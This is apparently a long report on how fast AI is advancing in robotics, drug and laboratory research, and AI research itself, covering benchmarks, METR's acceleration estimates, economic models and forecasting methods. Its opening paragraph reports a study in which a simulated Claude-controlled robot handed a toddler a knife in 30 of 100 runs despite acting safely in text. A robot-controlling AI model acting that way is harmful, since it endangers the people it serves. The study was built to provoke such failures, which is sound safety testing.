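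A robot in a home also has to understand what is going on around it. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues gave Claude models control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026). Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. When the researchers described the same situations in text, the models nearly always acted safely. The researchers designed the experiments to provoke failures, so the rates in real homes would be different, but a model that acts safely in text clearly doesn't necessarily do so when it controls a robot.

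### General-purpose models as robot controllers

The biggest change since February is that general-purpose AI models can now control robots directly. Previously, a language model planned the steps, such as "obtain a rag", and a separate model trained on robot demonstrations carried them out. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that GPT-6 Astra can itself specify each position of the robot's gripper. Conventional software then works out how the joints should turn.

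In September Robocurve, a two-person startup that tests robots, tried Astra on a real robot arm. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that each run cost $0.94, compared with $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1. With so few attempts, Astra's true success rate on the puzzle could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, but the difference between the two tasks is far too large to be luck. Fitting a piece into a slot requires more precise positioning than putting a block in a bowl.

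Astra looked less capable in a much larger test. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) put it through 2,100 trials of RoboDojo, a benchmark of robot tasks. Astra succeeded in only 22.48% of them, but still beat all 40 publicly listed robot-control models. It might have done better if allowed more steps, since *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that the usual step limits understate its ability.

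Combining Astra with a specialised model can help. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) paired Astra with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and reached 48% on part of RoboDojo. Anthropic found that supervision by its language models made a trained robot model slightly worse overall, but helped with tasks the robot model couldn't do alone.

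Astra is also slow, pausing for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Huxiu reports that when Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking, which takes 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds. In the Galbot Team's tests, Astra averaged about 23 million tokens per attempt alone and 12 million with help from π0.5.

Real workplaces are even harder. Robots' Last Exam, a test released on November 28, is set in places such as a milk-tea shop, a café and a checkout. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on its object-handling tasks, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

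Robots can improve quickly even while their scores are low. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot controllers by their odds of beating π0, an older model. The leader's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous 12 months. On precision tasks, the leader's odds rose 21-fold, after no measurable progress in the previous 12 months.

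The odds of success can rise that much while reliability stays poor. For example, raising the success rate from 1% to 17.5% multiplies the odds by 21. Playground also finds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Some of the jump may have come from general-purpose models overtaking specialised ones, which can happen only once. Three months is too short to tell whether the new pace will last.

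### The search for training data

Language models learned from the internet, but robots have no comparable store of examples. The largest open collection of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours, less than two years of full-time work for one person. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes how companies are trying to get more:

- **Filming people.** The startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics firms.
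- **Operating robots by hand.** In China, men in virtual-reality headsets steer humanoid robots as they open fridges and sweep up trash.
- **Wearing robot-like equipment.** Workers do everyday tasks in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move as a robot would and record what they do.

Video of people is the cheapest of these, but a human hand doesn't move like a gripper. Operating a robot records exactly the movements the robot has to learn, but each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. Scale AI, which has tried all three methods, collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot data in less than a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. That is about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

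Simulation is the main alternative. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 simulated environments, varying the scenes and cameras so the model would learn to cope with differences. The model could then control a real robot well enough to put an apple on a plate. But the researchers left out cloth, rope, food and tight-fitting parts, which today's simulators can't reproduce accurately enough. Much of the work in a kitchen or a laundry involves handling such things.

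Robots could eventually collect data while doing paid work, but they need data before anyone will pay for their work. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem". Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also predicts that the pace of progress will depend on good training data.

Astra's results weaken that view a little, because Astra topped the RoboDojo ranking without special robot training. But it does worst at tasks that require precise contact, such as fitting the puzzle piece, and demonstrations helped Physical Intelligence most on those tasks. Skilled manual work may therefore still require more demonstration data.

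### Remote work needs no hands

Slow progress on robot skills such as folding jeans doesn't stop AI agents from doing remote work such as preparing tax returns. The agents that failed projects in the Remote Labor Index produced poor visual work, misused software or didn't notice their own mistakes, and better robot hands wouldn't have fixed any of these problems.

Robotics and remote work could still improve together, because both use spatial understanding. Williams notes that people thought of trying Astra on robots after OpenAI showed how good it had become at 3D modelling. Freelance work includes a lot of 3D modelling, and AI agents have often failed at it. If models' spatial understanding improved slowly, both robotics and the automation of digital design would be delayed. Slow progress in robotics would then be a sign that automating some remote work will take longer, but not the cause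 of the delay.

### A job with 80% desk hours

Many office jobs aren't fully remote. A building surveyor, for example, might spend 32 hours of a 40-hour week reading plans, writing reports and answering email, and the other eight visiting buildings. If AI does all the desk work, the surveyor is still needed for the visits but can make five times as many.

If a firm with ten surveyors kept the same number of clients, it would then need only two surveyors. If lower prices brought in five times as many clients, it would keep all ten, and they would spend the whole week on site. Either way, AI would have automated 80% of the original hours without fully automating any job. Robots could make the remaining eight hours of site work cheaper, but AI doesn't need them to automate the other 32.

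Some of the work in those eight hours doesn't need the surveyor on site either. Suppose three of the hours are meetings that could be held by video, and tenants could save another hour by filming their own radiators. That would leave four hours of visits for each original week of work, so one surveyor could replace ten.

Physical work protects more jobs when nobody can predict when it will be needed. A laboratory manager may spend only a fifth of the week repairing equipment, but has to be in the building all week because a machine could fail at any moment. An employer who automates that manager's paperwork still has to pay someone to be there. Long journeys between sites also protect jobs, because they limit how many visits one surveyor can make.

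### When physical work becomes the scarce input

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Dingel and Neiman used surveys of working conditions and ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers were outdoors every day or mainly operated machinery.

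They considered 37% an upper limit on the share of jobs that people could do from home. The figure includes nearly all teaching, for instance, although many children learn badly through a screen. But it underestimates the amount of desk work, because it completely excludes jobs like the surveyor's. By this estimate, if every remote job were automated, at least 63% of jobs would still include some work that someone has to do in person.

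The remaining physical work would then become more valuable. Suppose half the cost of a house is desk work, such as design, permits and sales, and half is construction. If AI makes the desk work almost free, the price can fall by nearly half, and more people will want houses. But the same number of builders can build only about as many houses as before, so buyers compete for them and builders' pay rises. The shortage of builders limits how many houses get built, but AI would still do the desk work for them.

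*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts this into an equation. In its numerical example, cognitive and physical work are equally important:

*Y* = √(*X*𝒸 × *X*ₚ)

Here *Y* is the economy's output, *X*𝒸 is the amount of cognitive work and *X*ₚ is the amount of physical work. AI can fully take over either kind of work once there is enough computing to replace everyone who does it. The example assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ computing operations, ten million times as many as an hour of cognitive work. Computing capacity starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. Under these assumptions, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. In between, workers still earn half of all income.

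The paper also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate, because of limits such as energy or the need to react in real time. People would then keep those tasks forever, along with the half of all income that the tasks earn. The model's most doubtful assumption is that such tasks exist. A human body does them on the energy in a few meals, so no law of physics makes automating them infinitely expensive, although it could stay too expensive for a very long time.

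The 80-year gap in the example also comes from extreme numbers. The paper's estimates imply that physical work needs between 100 and ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and the example uses the top of that range. It also assumes that computing capacity grows by 22% a year, far slower than the recent growth of AI computing. With a 100-fold difference, the gap would be 23 years. If computing capacity also doubled every year, it would be less than seven years.

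Even with the paper's numbers, the difficulty of automating physical work doesn't delay the automation of remote work. When AI takes over cognitive work depends on how much computing power exists and how much that work requires. If physical work were a thousand times harder to automate, AI would still take over cognitive work after 11.5 years.

The model leaves out the physical work that AI itself depends on. People have to build the data centres that AI runs in, wire them and connect them to power stations. If electricians became scarce enough, computing capacity would grow more slowly, and AI would take longer to automate remote work too.

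### Can AI speed up robots, or direct human hands?

Designing and programming a robot is largely desk work, so automating desk work should speed up robotics. In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of employees who weren't robotics experts to program a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did everything the teams had managed, about 20 times as fast as the fastest team.

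Models can also help make the training data that robots lack. Huxiu describes a researcher who gave Astra recordings of a real robot at work. Astra worked out the camera positions and physical properties and built a simulation in which the robot's actions could be replayed and tested. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra widely in this way, which could speed up robotics even if Astra stays too slow to control robots.

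But better programming doesn't shorten every step. A company that wants to know whether a gripper still works after a million grasps has to run it through a million grasps, or trust a simulation of wear. The robot-dog tasks also mostly involved connecting to a finished machine and writing software for it, so the 20-fold gain is weak evidence of how fast AI could improve robot hands.

Another reply is that AI can direct people. A worker could point a phone camera at a broken boiler and follow an AI's instructions on which valve to close and which part to replace. The original robot-dog experiment offers some support, since the team with access to Claude got much more done than the team without, although the experiment tested technical knowledge more than manual skill. AI guidance could shorten a technician's training, but it can't replace the practice needed to solder a pipe neatly, and many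 places require a licence for such work.

AI guidance would therefore help most with physical tasks that are easy to do but hard to diagnose, and least with surgery or fine carpentry. It could also let displaced office workers move into physical jobs sooner, which would relieve the shortage of manual workers without any progress in robotics.

### Building enough robots

AI for remote work can reach every customer with a computer as soon as there is enough computing power to run it, but physical work also needs machines. According to the Chinese finance site CFi.CN, companies shipped about 18,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, roughly six times as many as in 2024, and one forecast puts 2026 shipments in China alone at 62,500. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT had made 10,000 humanoids by March 2026 and 15,000 about three months later, Robotics Insider reports.

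These numbers are tiny compared with the workforce. If factories made 62,500 robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would take almost ten years to build 50 million. That would be enough to fill about half of the US jobs that people can't do from home, assuming each robot replaced one worker and never wore out. If output tripled every year, it would take almost seven years.

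The calculation overstates the delay in one respect, because many jobs don't need a humanoid robot. Rivière and Denain found that other designs usually suit industry better, and Amazon already has more than a million simpler robots, most with limited autonomy. Trade policy could lengthen the delay, especially in countries that depend on Chinese factories. *Year of the Robot* (Forrest and Caravello, 2026) discusses new American restrictions on robot imports.

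Companies could build robot factories while robots' skills are still improving. If they sell large numbers of robots for simple work now, a later software update could let those robots do harder tasks, provided their hands and sensors are good enough.

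## How much does the need for experiments slow research done by AI?

Researchers have to wait for an experiment to run before they can get its result, whereas a company can build robot factories before robots are ready for the work. How much this wait slows research done by AI depends on the experiment. To test a drug, researchers have to give it to patients and wait months or years, and AI can't make a body respond any sooner. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so computing power and the choice of what to test matter more there.

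AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. It is much less certain whether the acceleration can sustain itself, and the most careful recent calculation put it almost exactly at the threshold for doing so.

### One drug from start to finish

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

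| Stage | What happened | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the drug | About 18 months, ending in early 2021 | Most of it |
| Animal tests and first tests in people | Phase 1 safety trials began in 2022 | Planning and analysis |
| First tests in patients (Phase 2a) | 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks; results published in June 2025 | Recruitment and paperwork, but not the 12 weeks |
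| Large trial (Phase 3) | First patient dosed on September 9, 2026 | Recruitment and paperwork, but not the treatment |
| Approval | Three to four years after Phase 3 began, if all goes well | Preparing the application |

In the Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. Only 18 people took that dose, so Insilico needs a much larger trial.

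If regulators approve rentosertib in late 2029 or 2030, the project will have taken ten or eleven years. The stage that AI shortened most took only a year and a half. If that stage would have taken four years without AI, then AI shortened a project of about thirteen years by two and a half.

Only about two years of the decade is unavoidable waiting for test results. Large trials for this disease often treat people for about a year, because lung function declines slowly. Phase 2a adds 12 weeks, and animal tests add some months. The rest of the decade goes on work such as designing the drug, manufacturing it, finding patients, raising money and satisfying regulators. AI could speed up some of that work, but even if all of it took no time, the drug would arrive only about five times as fast.

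AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test, since most drugs that enter human trials fail. If one in ten succeeded today and AI raised that to one in five, companies would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, even if no trial ended sooner.

### A laboratory run by an AI model

Some laboratory experiments take hours instead of years, and robots can do many of them at once. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply with cell-free synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch.

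Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of making the protein fell from $698 per gram, the best earlier result, to $422, a 40% reduction. People still prepared the ingredients and looked after the equipment. The tests covered only one easily measured protein, so they don't show that the recipe would work as well for others.

The experiment suited AI because each round produced thousands of clear measurements, an average of 6,000 before GPT-5 had to choose what to test next. A Phase 3 trial gives one main result after years of work, so a model can learn very little from it in time to improve the same drug.

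### Could biology still move ten times faster?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argued that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He accepted that experiments take time, but thought that a few discoveries account for much of the progress and that talent limits how often people make them. For example, scientists noticed CRISPR patterns in bacterial DNA in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. A more capable researcher might have developed the tool much sooner with the same data.

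Amodei also argued that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The statistics support this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. He predicted a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because experiments on cells and animals take a minimum amount of time and often have to be done one after another.

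The economist Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 growth model described earlier, has also modelled research as a set of tasks that depend on one another. In this model, as with weak links in an economy, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit the result.

In such a model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Amodei's tenfold gain would require AI to become almost infinitely productive at 90% of research tasks, weighted by importance. If experiments and trials that AI couldn't speed up made up 30% of the tasks, research could become at most about 3.3 times as fast. Amodei could reply that better ideas reduce the number of experiments needed, an effect that a model with a fixed list of tasks leaves out. He may well be right about discoveries that can be made from existing data. But the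 whole process of developing a new drug could move ten times as fast only if regulators accepted much less human testing.

### What AI researchers do all day

AI researchers can often do a whole project on a computer. A typical project involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, training a model, analysing the result and deciding what to do next. If training takes half the time in each cycle of this work, then by Amdahl's law, instant coding and analysis would at most double the speed of research. Further gains would have to come from faster training, smaller experiments or better choices about which experiments to run.

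To follow such changes, researchers need to know which tasks the job involves. The official American catalogue of occupations is too vague, with tasks such as analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software." Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty narrower tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. For example, it separates watching a training run and restoring it after a fault from keeping the hardware working. Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times.

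Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves it. At 5, AI needs little or no human involvement.

The ratings are Epoch's judgments, which it calls quite subjective, and it published the list in June, before the latest models came out. An average would also hide the few low-rated tasks that might determine how fast research goes. Some tasks could disappear, since AIs doing research might not need to write summary memos for one another.

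Anthropic has a more detailed inventory. Its staff sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by working time and rated how far AI had automated each. But Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain to be automated.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI has used Epoch's categories to study its own researchers. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it now had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. OpenAI published a follow-up in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*.

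The follow-up estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human help. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Work given to agents | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
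| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

Progress on these tasks has been fast. In seven months, the odds of success nearly tripled on the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold on the longer ones. In the MIT study of written work, the odds of success on 90-minute tasks rose by about half in 15 months.

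The trend in OpenAI's figures is more trustworthy than the exact levels. For the September figures, an AI classifier examined the agents' work, estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many that required judgment. AI judges can also rate work too highly, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects.

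OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers had learned to hand over only suitable work, success would have risen even without better models. If they had started giving agents harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

The gap between monitoring and serving code is surprising because AI is supposed to be especially good at programming. Serving code, which runs models for users, has to be fast and reliable on a very large system, and a short test may not reveal a problem. An agent monitoring a run, by contrast, can compare incoming measurements with expected ones. A high score on one kind of programming therefore doesn't guarantee success at another.

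People were also still helping a lot. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced, but that is a poor measure of its importance, since a decision about what to study can be one sentence long. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development."

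### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success at individual tasks doesn't show whether research as a whole is faster. METR tried to measure that directly at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

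The METR team was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The twofold figure is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported, without that qualification, that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

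Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer, unreleased models fit a lasting acceleration better. Outsiders can't examine those models, so they have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is the strongest evidence that experiments are not yet holding AI research back, but it is also the hardest to check, because METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

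The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions: Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment or see the removed evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

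### More code and more research

The amount of code that researchers write has grown much more than research has accelerated. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This is his personal view, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

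An invented example shows how the two numbers can be consistent. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half on everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. AI then speeds up coding so much that the researcher produces eight times as much code in only about 17% of the day. That leaves time for about 1.7 times as much of the other work, and total research output rises about 2.7-fold.

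The calculation assumes that the new code is as useful and as concise as the old. AI often makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, so each line may now be worth less. Kwa makes the same assumption, which is probably the weakest part of his estimate.

Epoch asked AI judges to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex program would take an experienced engineer without AI, instead of counting lines of code. Mantell and Stewart report that in the second quarter of 2026, 41 core contributors did more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of such work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could do that much in a day without help, so AI almost certainly explains many of those days. But the figure provides little information about the other 92%, and the AI judges may have overestimated how long the work would take without AI.

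### Is computing power the real limit?

When AI makes code easier to write, more experiments compete for the same chips. OpenAI says computing power already limits its progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more computing power than a year earlier, so AI agents explain only part of the increase.

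An accidental test at OpenAI suggests that chips were scarce. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power allocated to that class of model in the affected research fell by 59.2%. Researchers increased their use of other models enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so total use barely fell. They evidently had other experiments worth running, though one week at one company doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

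OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Taken literally, these answers mean that adding agents was worth as much as adding 43% more computing power or 67% more people. The question was hypothetical, but researchers held back only by a shortage of computing power wouldn't have offered to give up so much of it.

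Agents use computing power too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment, so a company with thousands of automated researchers would have to divide its chips between running them and testing their ideas.

### How far can researchers work in parallel?

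More researchers don't help much if each has to wait for another's result. In a report summarised by Mantell and Stewart, Philip Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, argues that economic models of AI research overlook this. The models usually assume that each doubling in the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

Suppose a discovery requires 12 experiments in sequence, each taking a week, and that 1,000 researchers can complete it in 12 weeks. Every further doubling of the researchers couldn't speed up the work by 40%, because about a million researchers would then finish in three days, which is less time than one experiment takes. The extra researchers could try many versions of every experiment at once, or find a route with fewer steps, but they would still have to wait for any result that the next step depended on.

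Trammell concludes that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining work could delay or even prevent a runaway acceleration. The objection is that AI research has more ways around these limits than biology does. Researchers can test an idea on a small model that trains in hours, although some results don't hold for larger models. Copies of the same AI may also coordinate better than thousands of people. The summary doesn't estimate where the limit lies, so Trammell's argument gives more reason to doubt the most extreme speeds than to expect a slowdown soon.

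### When automated research speeds itself up

Better AI can improve AI research, which then produces better AI. But this loop can fade, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each further improvement takes more work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates which effect is stronger when a company gets no more chips or staff. Progress that keeps accelerating under these conditions is called a "software intelligence explosion".

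Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve quickly enough, and neither can replace the other.

Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. Under that assumption, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to 4,000 more would produce about 3.4 times as much research as the people alone if AI could do half of the tasks. Unlimited chips would raise that to only 5.9 times, because people would still have to do the other half. This weak-link problem eases as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. If AI could do 90% of them, the limit with unlimited chips would be more than 360 times.

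But this laboratory doesn't have unlimited chips. Once AI can do 80% of the tasks, output reaches five times the original level, the equivalent of 5,000 researchers. Learning the remaining tasks doesn't raise output, because the same AI workforce would be spread across more kinds of work. Output can rise further only if AI becomes more efficient, so that the same chips do the work of more researchers.

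Tadepalli measures each improvement against growth in research effort:

efficiency returns = *e* / *R*

capability returns = (*k* × *s* × *h*) / ((1 − *σ*) × *R*)

Here *R* is the growth rate of research effort, which Tadepalli estimates from staff numbers at AI companies. AI's efficiency grows at rate *e*, and its time horizon grows at rate *h*. The part of the horizon's growth that comes from better software rather than more computing power is *s*, and *k* describes how quickly long tasks become rare. The elasticity of substitution is *σ*. If both results are above one, each round of progress speeds up the next enough for research to keep accelerating.

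| Quantity | Main estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI's efficiency, *e* | 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year) |
| Growth in research effort, *R* | 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year) |
| Growth in the time horizon, *h* | 1.93 (about 6.9-fold a year) |
| Share of that growth due to software, *s* | 0.46 |
| Rarity of long tasks, *k* | 1.31 |
| Elasticity of substitution, *σ* | 0.61 |
| **Efficiency returns** | **1.07** |
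| **Capability returns** | **3.45** |

Each time total research effort to date doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress going. Capability exceeds its own requirement by a much wider margin. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people did 20% of the work, they would do 8% after one doubling and about 3% after two.

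In Tadepalli's model, research can keep accelerating even though AI never does quite all of the work, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. If it shrinks too slowly, people eventually become the limit and progress slows, however efficient AI is at everything else.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Research sped itself up indefinitely in 49% of them. Low efficiency alone prevented this in 37%, low capability alone in 7%, and both fell short in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. The firmer result is that efficiency was the lower of the two numbers in 80% of simulations.

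Better data on efficiency would do more to settle the question than any other data. An explosion happened in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. But published estimates of that growth differ about tenfold. The most relevant estimate is based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test, and it covers only a short period.

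The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is a serious gap because OpenAI expects this bottleneck to become more important. Tadepalli acknowledges the omission and notes that estimates of how well researchers can replace computing power range from easily to not at all. If they can't, a million automated researchers without extra chips would produce little more than a thousand would. If they can do so easily, choosing better experiments would make up for many of the missing chips.

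The capability estimate is also more optimistic than it looks, because it assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But length is only one reason a task is hard, as OpenAI's results for monitoring and serving code suggest. Deciding which of two ideas deserves a month of computing might take a senior researcher an hour, yet AI may learn to do it much later than a week-long programming task. If many human tasks are like that, doubling the time horizon would remove far fewer than 60% of them. METR's more recent doubling time of about 3.6 months would raise the estimate to roughly 4, but the new estimate would rely on the same assumption.

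Trammell's objection applies here too. The equations assume that adding researchers keeps helping at the same rate, and Tadepalli takes his growth rates from a period when laboratories were much smaller than a company with millions of AI researchers would be. The calculation suggests that human thinking might not hold AI research back, at least if measured progress carries over to research judgment, but it can't settle whether the need for experiments would.

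### Would faster AI research help with skills that need real-world data?

Faster AI research could help robots and office agents learn more from the data they already have. In the MIT economists' model of data, with *η* at 0.2, doubling *f* (how well a task turns data into productivity) has the same effect as collecting 32 times as much data. The largest open collection of robot recordings has 3,500 hours, so 32 times as much would be 112,000 hours.

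Research could also produce more realistic simulators, such as a better model of cloth or a more convincing simulated customer, which would let AI practise work that it now has to learn from the real thing. Researchers can do most of this development on a computer, but they still need recordings of real cloth and real customers to check the simulators' accuracy.

Automated researchers may be slow to make such improvements because feedback on sales is slow. This makes selling hard to learn, and it also makes it hard to tell whether a new way of training a sales agent works. METR's twofold acceleration is for well-defined tasks, so we can't assume that AI's progress in management or plumbing has doubled in speed too.

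Money can shorten some of these delays. A company that needs 100,000 hours of recordings of people folding laundry can hire 1,000 people and finish in less than three weeks of full-time work. But five years of follow-up on a new drug takes five years, however many people the company hires. AI research could therefore help close the gap in laundry folding long before the gap in judging the long-term safety of drugs, even if AI is equally weak at both today.

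## When do forecasters expect the slow skills to catch up?

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do all office work range from 2027 to the 2040s. The range is wide because there is little data on the slow skills, so forecasters have to guess how long each will take. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several sceptics expect little disruption outside programming and mathematics by 2028.

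Over the past two years, forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming. Their forecasts for jobs and economic growth have been more accurate, since most of them expected little change and there has been little so far.

### The "benchmarks and gaps" method

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. To support those dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This AI could do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and the company could run 30 copies of it per engineer on 5% of its computing power.

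Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", has three steps:

1. Estimate when AI will saturate a hard benchmark, meaning that it gets about as high a score as anyone could.
2. List the gaps between doing well on the benchmark and doing the real job.
3. Estimate how many months AI needs to close each gap, and add them up.

The benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of computer-scored research-engineering tasks from METR, such as making training code run faster. The median score for skilled people was 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI had reached about 0.6 by making several attempts and keeping the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person would average. A logistic curve through past AI scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

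The table gives their median estimates for the gaps and those of professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. All figures are in months of progress at AI's 2024 rate.

| Gap between RE-Bench and the job | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
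| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
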